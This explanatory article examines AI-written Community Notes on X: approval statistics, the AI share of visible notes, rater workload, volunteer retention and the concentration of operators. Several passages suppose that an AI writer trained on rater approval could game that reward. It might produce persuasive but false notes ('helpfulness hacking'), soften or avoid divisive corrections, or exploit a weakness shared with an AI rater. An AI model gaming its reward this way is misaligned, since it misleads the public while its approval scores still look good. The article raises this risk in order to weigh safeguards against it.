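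A further test recalculated the scores using only the 13,721 ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Of the AI notes, 2.40% passed the threshold, compared with 1.89% of the human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test removes the effect of having different raters, but reading one note can still influence how a person rates the next. Someone who has just read a good human correction may find a later AI note redundant, or may trust it more because the two agree.

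The studies make it likely that a well-built AI writer can match an average volunteer on posts that people have flagged, and that raters often prefer its tone and sources. They don't show that AI notes are right 88.8% of the time, because neither the success rate nor the ratings measure whether a note is true.

### From 7% of notes to half of those on display

AI writers produced 7.4% of the notes in Purnell's data. Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. These figures can both be right because they count different notes in different periods.

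Purnell's figure is an average over seven months that began with almost no AI notes. The AI share of all notes written rose from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026. X also showed AI notes twice as often as human ones, so AI notes made up 13.9% of the visible notes over the whole period. If X showed human notes at their usual rate in February, AI notes made up about 20% of the visible notes that month. The share was 22.9% around March, according to Indicator's own tracker.

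If X still showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes in May, AI writers needed to write only one note for every two human notes to account for half of the visible ones. The growth since March was still very fast, probably in part because X had been giving successful AI writers access to more posts.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Raters can approve a false note because it confirms something both camps already believe, or because it sounds neutral and lists many sources that nobody opens. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on approval may become very good at writing such notes, and call this "helpfulness hacking". The risk resembles what happened in the experiments where evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RL, but a misleading note on X would reach people who had not asked a question.

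Renée DiResta, a researcher of online rumours who built an AI writer for the 2026 midterm elections, explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (Agents of Influence) that even an accurate, neutral note may not win enough approval to appear. If many people in one camp believe an election was rigged, a correct note about it will divide raters, and the scheme is designed to hold back notes that divide them. A model trained with RLCF would then earn little reward for such corrections, and might learn to avoid the subject or soften the correction until both sides accept it.

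Supporters of the scheme reply that volunteers can open the sources and mark a note as incorrect, so they aren't voting only on whether they like its conclusion. They add that a correction from a professional fact-checker is of limited use to people who distrust fact-checkers. This is a good reason to let the public decide which notes to show, but a weaker reason to use the same votes as the only reward in training, because training would then not reward accuracy beyond what raters can detect.

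As an independent check, X could pay people with different political views and relevant expertise to investigate a random sample of notes, including some that raters rejected. A developer could use their findings as a second reward, or refuse to release a new AI writer whose approval rises while its accuracy falls. Li and colleagues suggest debates between AI systems, which might also help raters find errors, provided that the system that argues better is usually right.

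### Who has time to rate the notes?

AI writers can't rate notes, but they can produce them much faster than people can judge them. In Purnell's data, each AI note received an average of 54.8 ratings. At that rate, 30,000 AI notes a month would use about 1.6 million ratings, a third of what volunteers supplied in an average month of the study.

Purnell answers that AI notes make better use of raters' time. Volunteers gave 304 ratings for every AI note that X showed and 908 for every human one. But the ratings are useful only if the note was worth having. In about half of the "not helpful" ratings for AI notes, raters said that no note was needed, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one example, the AI writer correctly explained where a character in a meme came from but missed that the post was a joke.

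Operators can reduce this waste by checking whether a post makes a serious claim before writing a note, and X uses quotas to penalize writers whose notes often fail. Li and colleagues also suggest reusing approved notes when the same claim returns, which saves a lot of work but causes trouble if the new post quotes the claim to mock it.

Purnell proposes showing raters the notes of successful writers first. This would probably get more notes published, but new writers would have trouble collecting the ratings they need to become successful. Also showing raters some randomly chosen notes would give newcomers a chance and reveal whether established writers were getting worse.

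His other proposal is to let AI systems rate notes, giving their ratings less weight than people's. They would learn from human ratings across the political spectrum, much like the reward model in RLCF. If X used similar models to train the writers and to rate the notes, a draft that exploited a weakness in one would probably get past the other. It would be safer to use AI raters only to sort which notes people should look at first.

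### Will people keep writing?

The number of human writers was already falling before AI notes appeared. An Indicator article describes a study its author conducted with Zahra Arjmandi-Lari and Tom Stafford, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Each month in 2024, between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note, and the number mostly declined in 2025. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

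The researchers also compared people whose first note scored just above the publication threshold of 0.4 with people whose first note scored just below it. The notes should be of similar quality, so the main difference is that X published one group's notes. Publication made people 5% more likely to write again. The effect is small, but most beginners never get that encouragement, because X publishes only about one note in ten. Even fewer will get it if AI writers add notes to the same posts first or use up the raters' time.

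So far, the number of notes volunteers write doesn't show that they are leaving because of AI. They wrote about 60,000 notes in September 2025 and 69,000 in February 2026, while AI output rose from 93 notes to more than 8,000. Miller and colleagues conclude from an evaluation in June 2026 that AI notes supplement human work. But fewer volunteers could be writing more notes each. To find out whether volunteers are leaving, X would have to track how many beginners stay and how many people rate notes, since a volunteer who gives up writing may also stop rating.

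Collaborative Notes could give people another reason to take part, because a suggestion takes less time than a complete note and the volunteer finds out what happened to it. It could also turn experienced note writers into unpaid editors for Grok. If X's public data included how many people who make suggestions go on to write their own notes, it would show which is happening.

### A few writers in place of thousands

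Thousands of people choose the subjects, sources and wording of human-written notes. Li and colleagues worry that AI writers will converge on one inoffensive style. Their sources already look less varied. In Purnell's data, ten websites account for about 30% of the links in AI notes, compared with about 4% in human notes. Some of those sites are news agencies and fact-checkers, so relying on them isn't a fault in itself. But an error or gap in their coverage would affect many notes.

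There may be even fewer operators than accounts. Indicator described the people behind the bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, and Purnell wrote that nobody outside X knew who they were. DiResta later reported that X runs the six dominant AI writers. If so, one company writes a large share of the notes, sets the rules for rating them and could train its models on the results. Volunteers still control which notes appear, but a change to the company's software could alter the tone and subject matter of that share overnight.

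A reward for originality might make the wording more varied without making the research more independent. AI writers from different organisations, with different models and search tools, would do more to make the research independent. X could also limit how many visible notes come from one operator, although it would then show fewer notes until other operators contributed more.

Raters can protect the public from a slanted note by rejecting it, but they can't rate a note that nobody has written. If the main AI writers all overlook a false claim in a language with few speakers or about a local election, the omission won't lower their high approval rates. Li and colleagues rely on human writers to notice such gaps, which is another reason for X to keep human writers.
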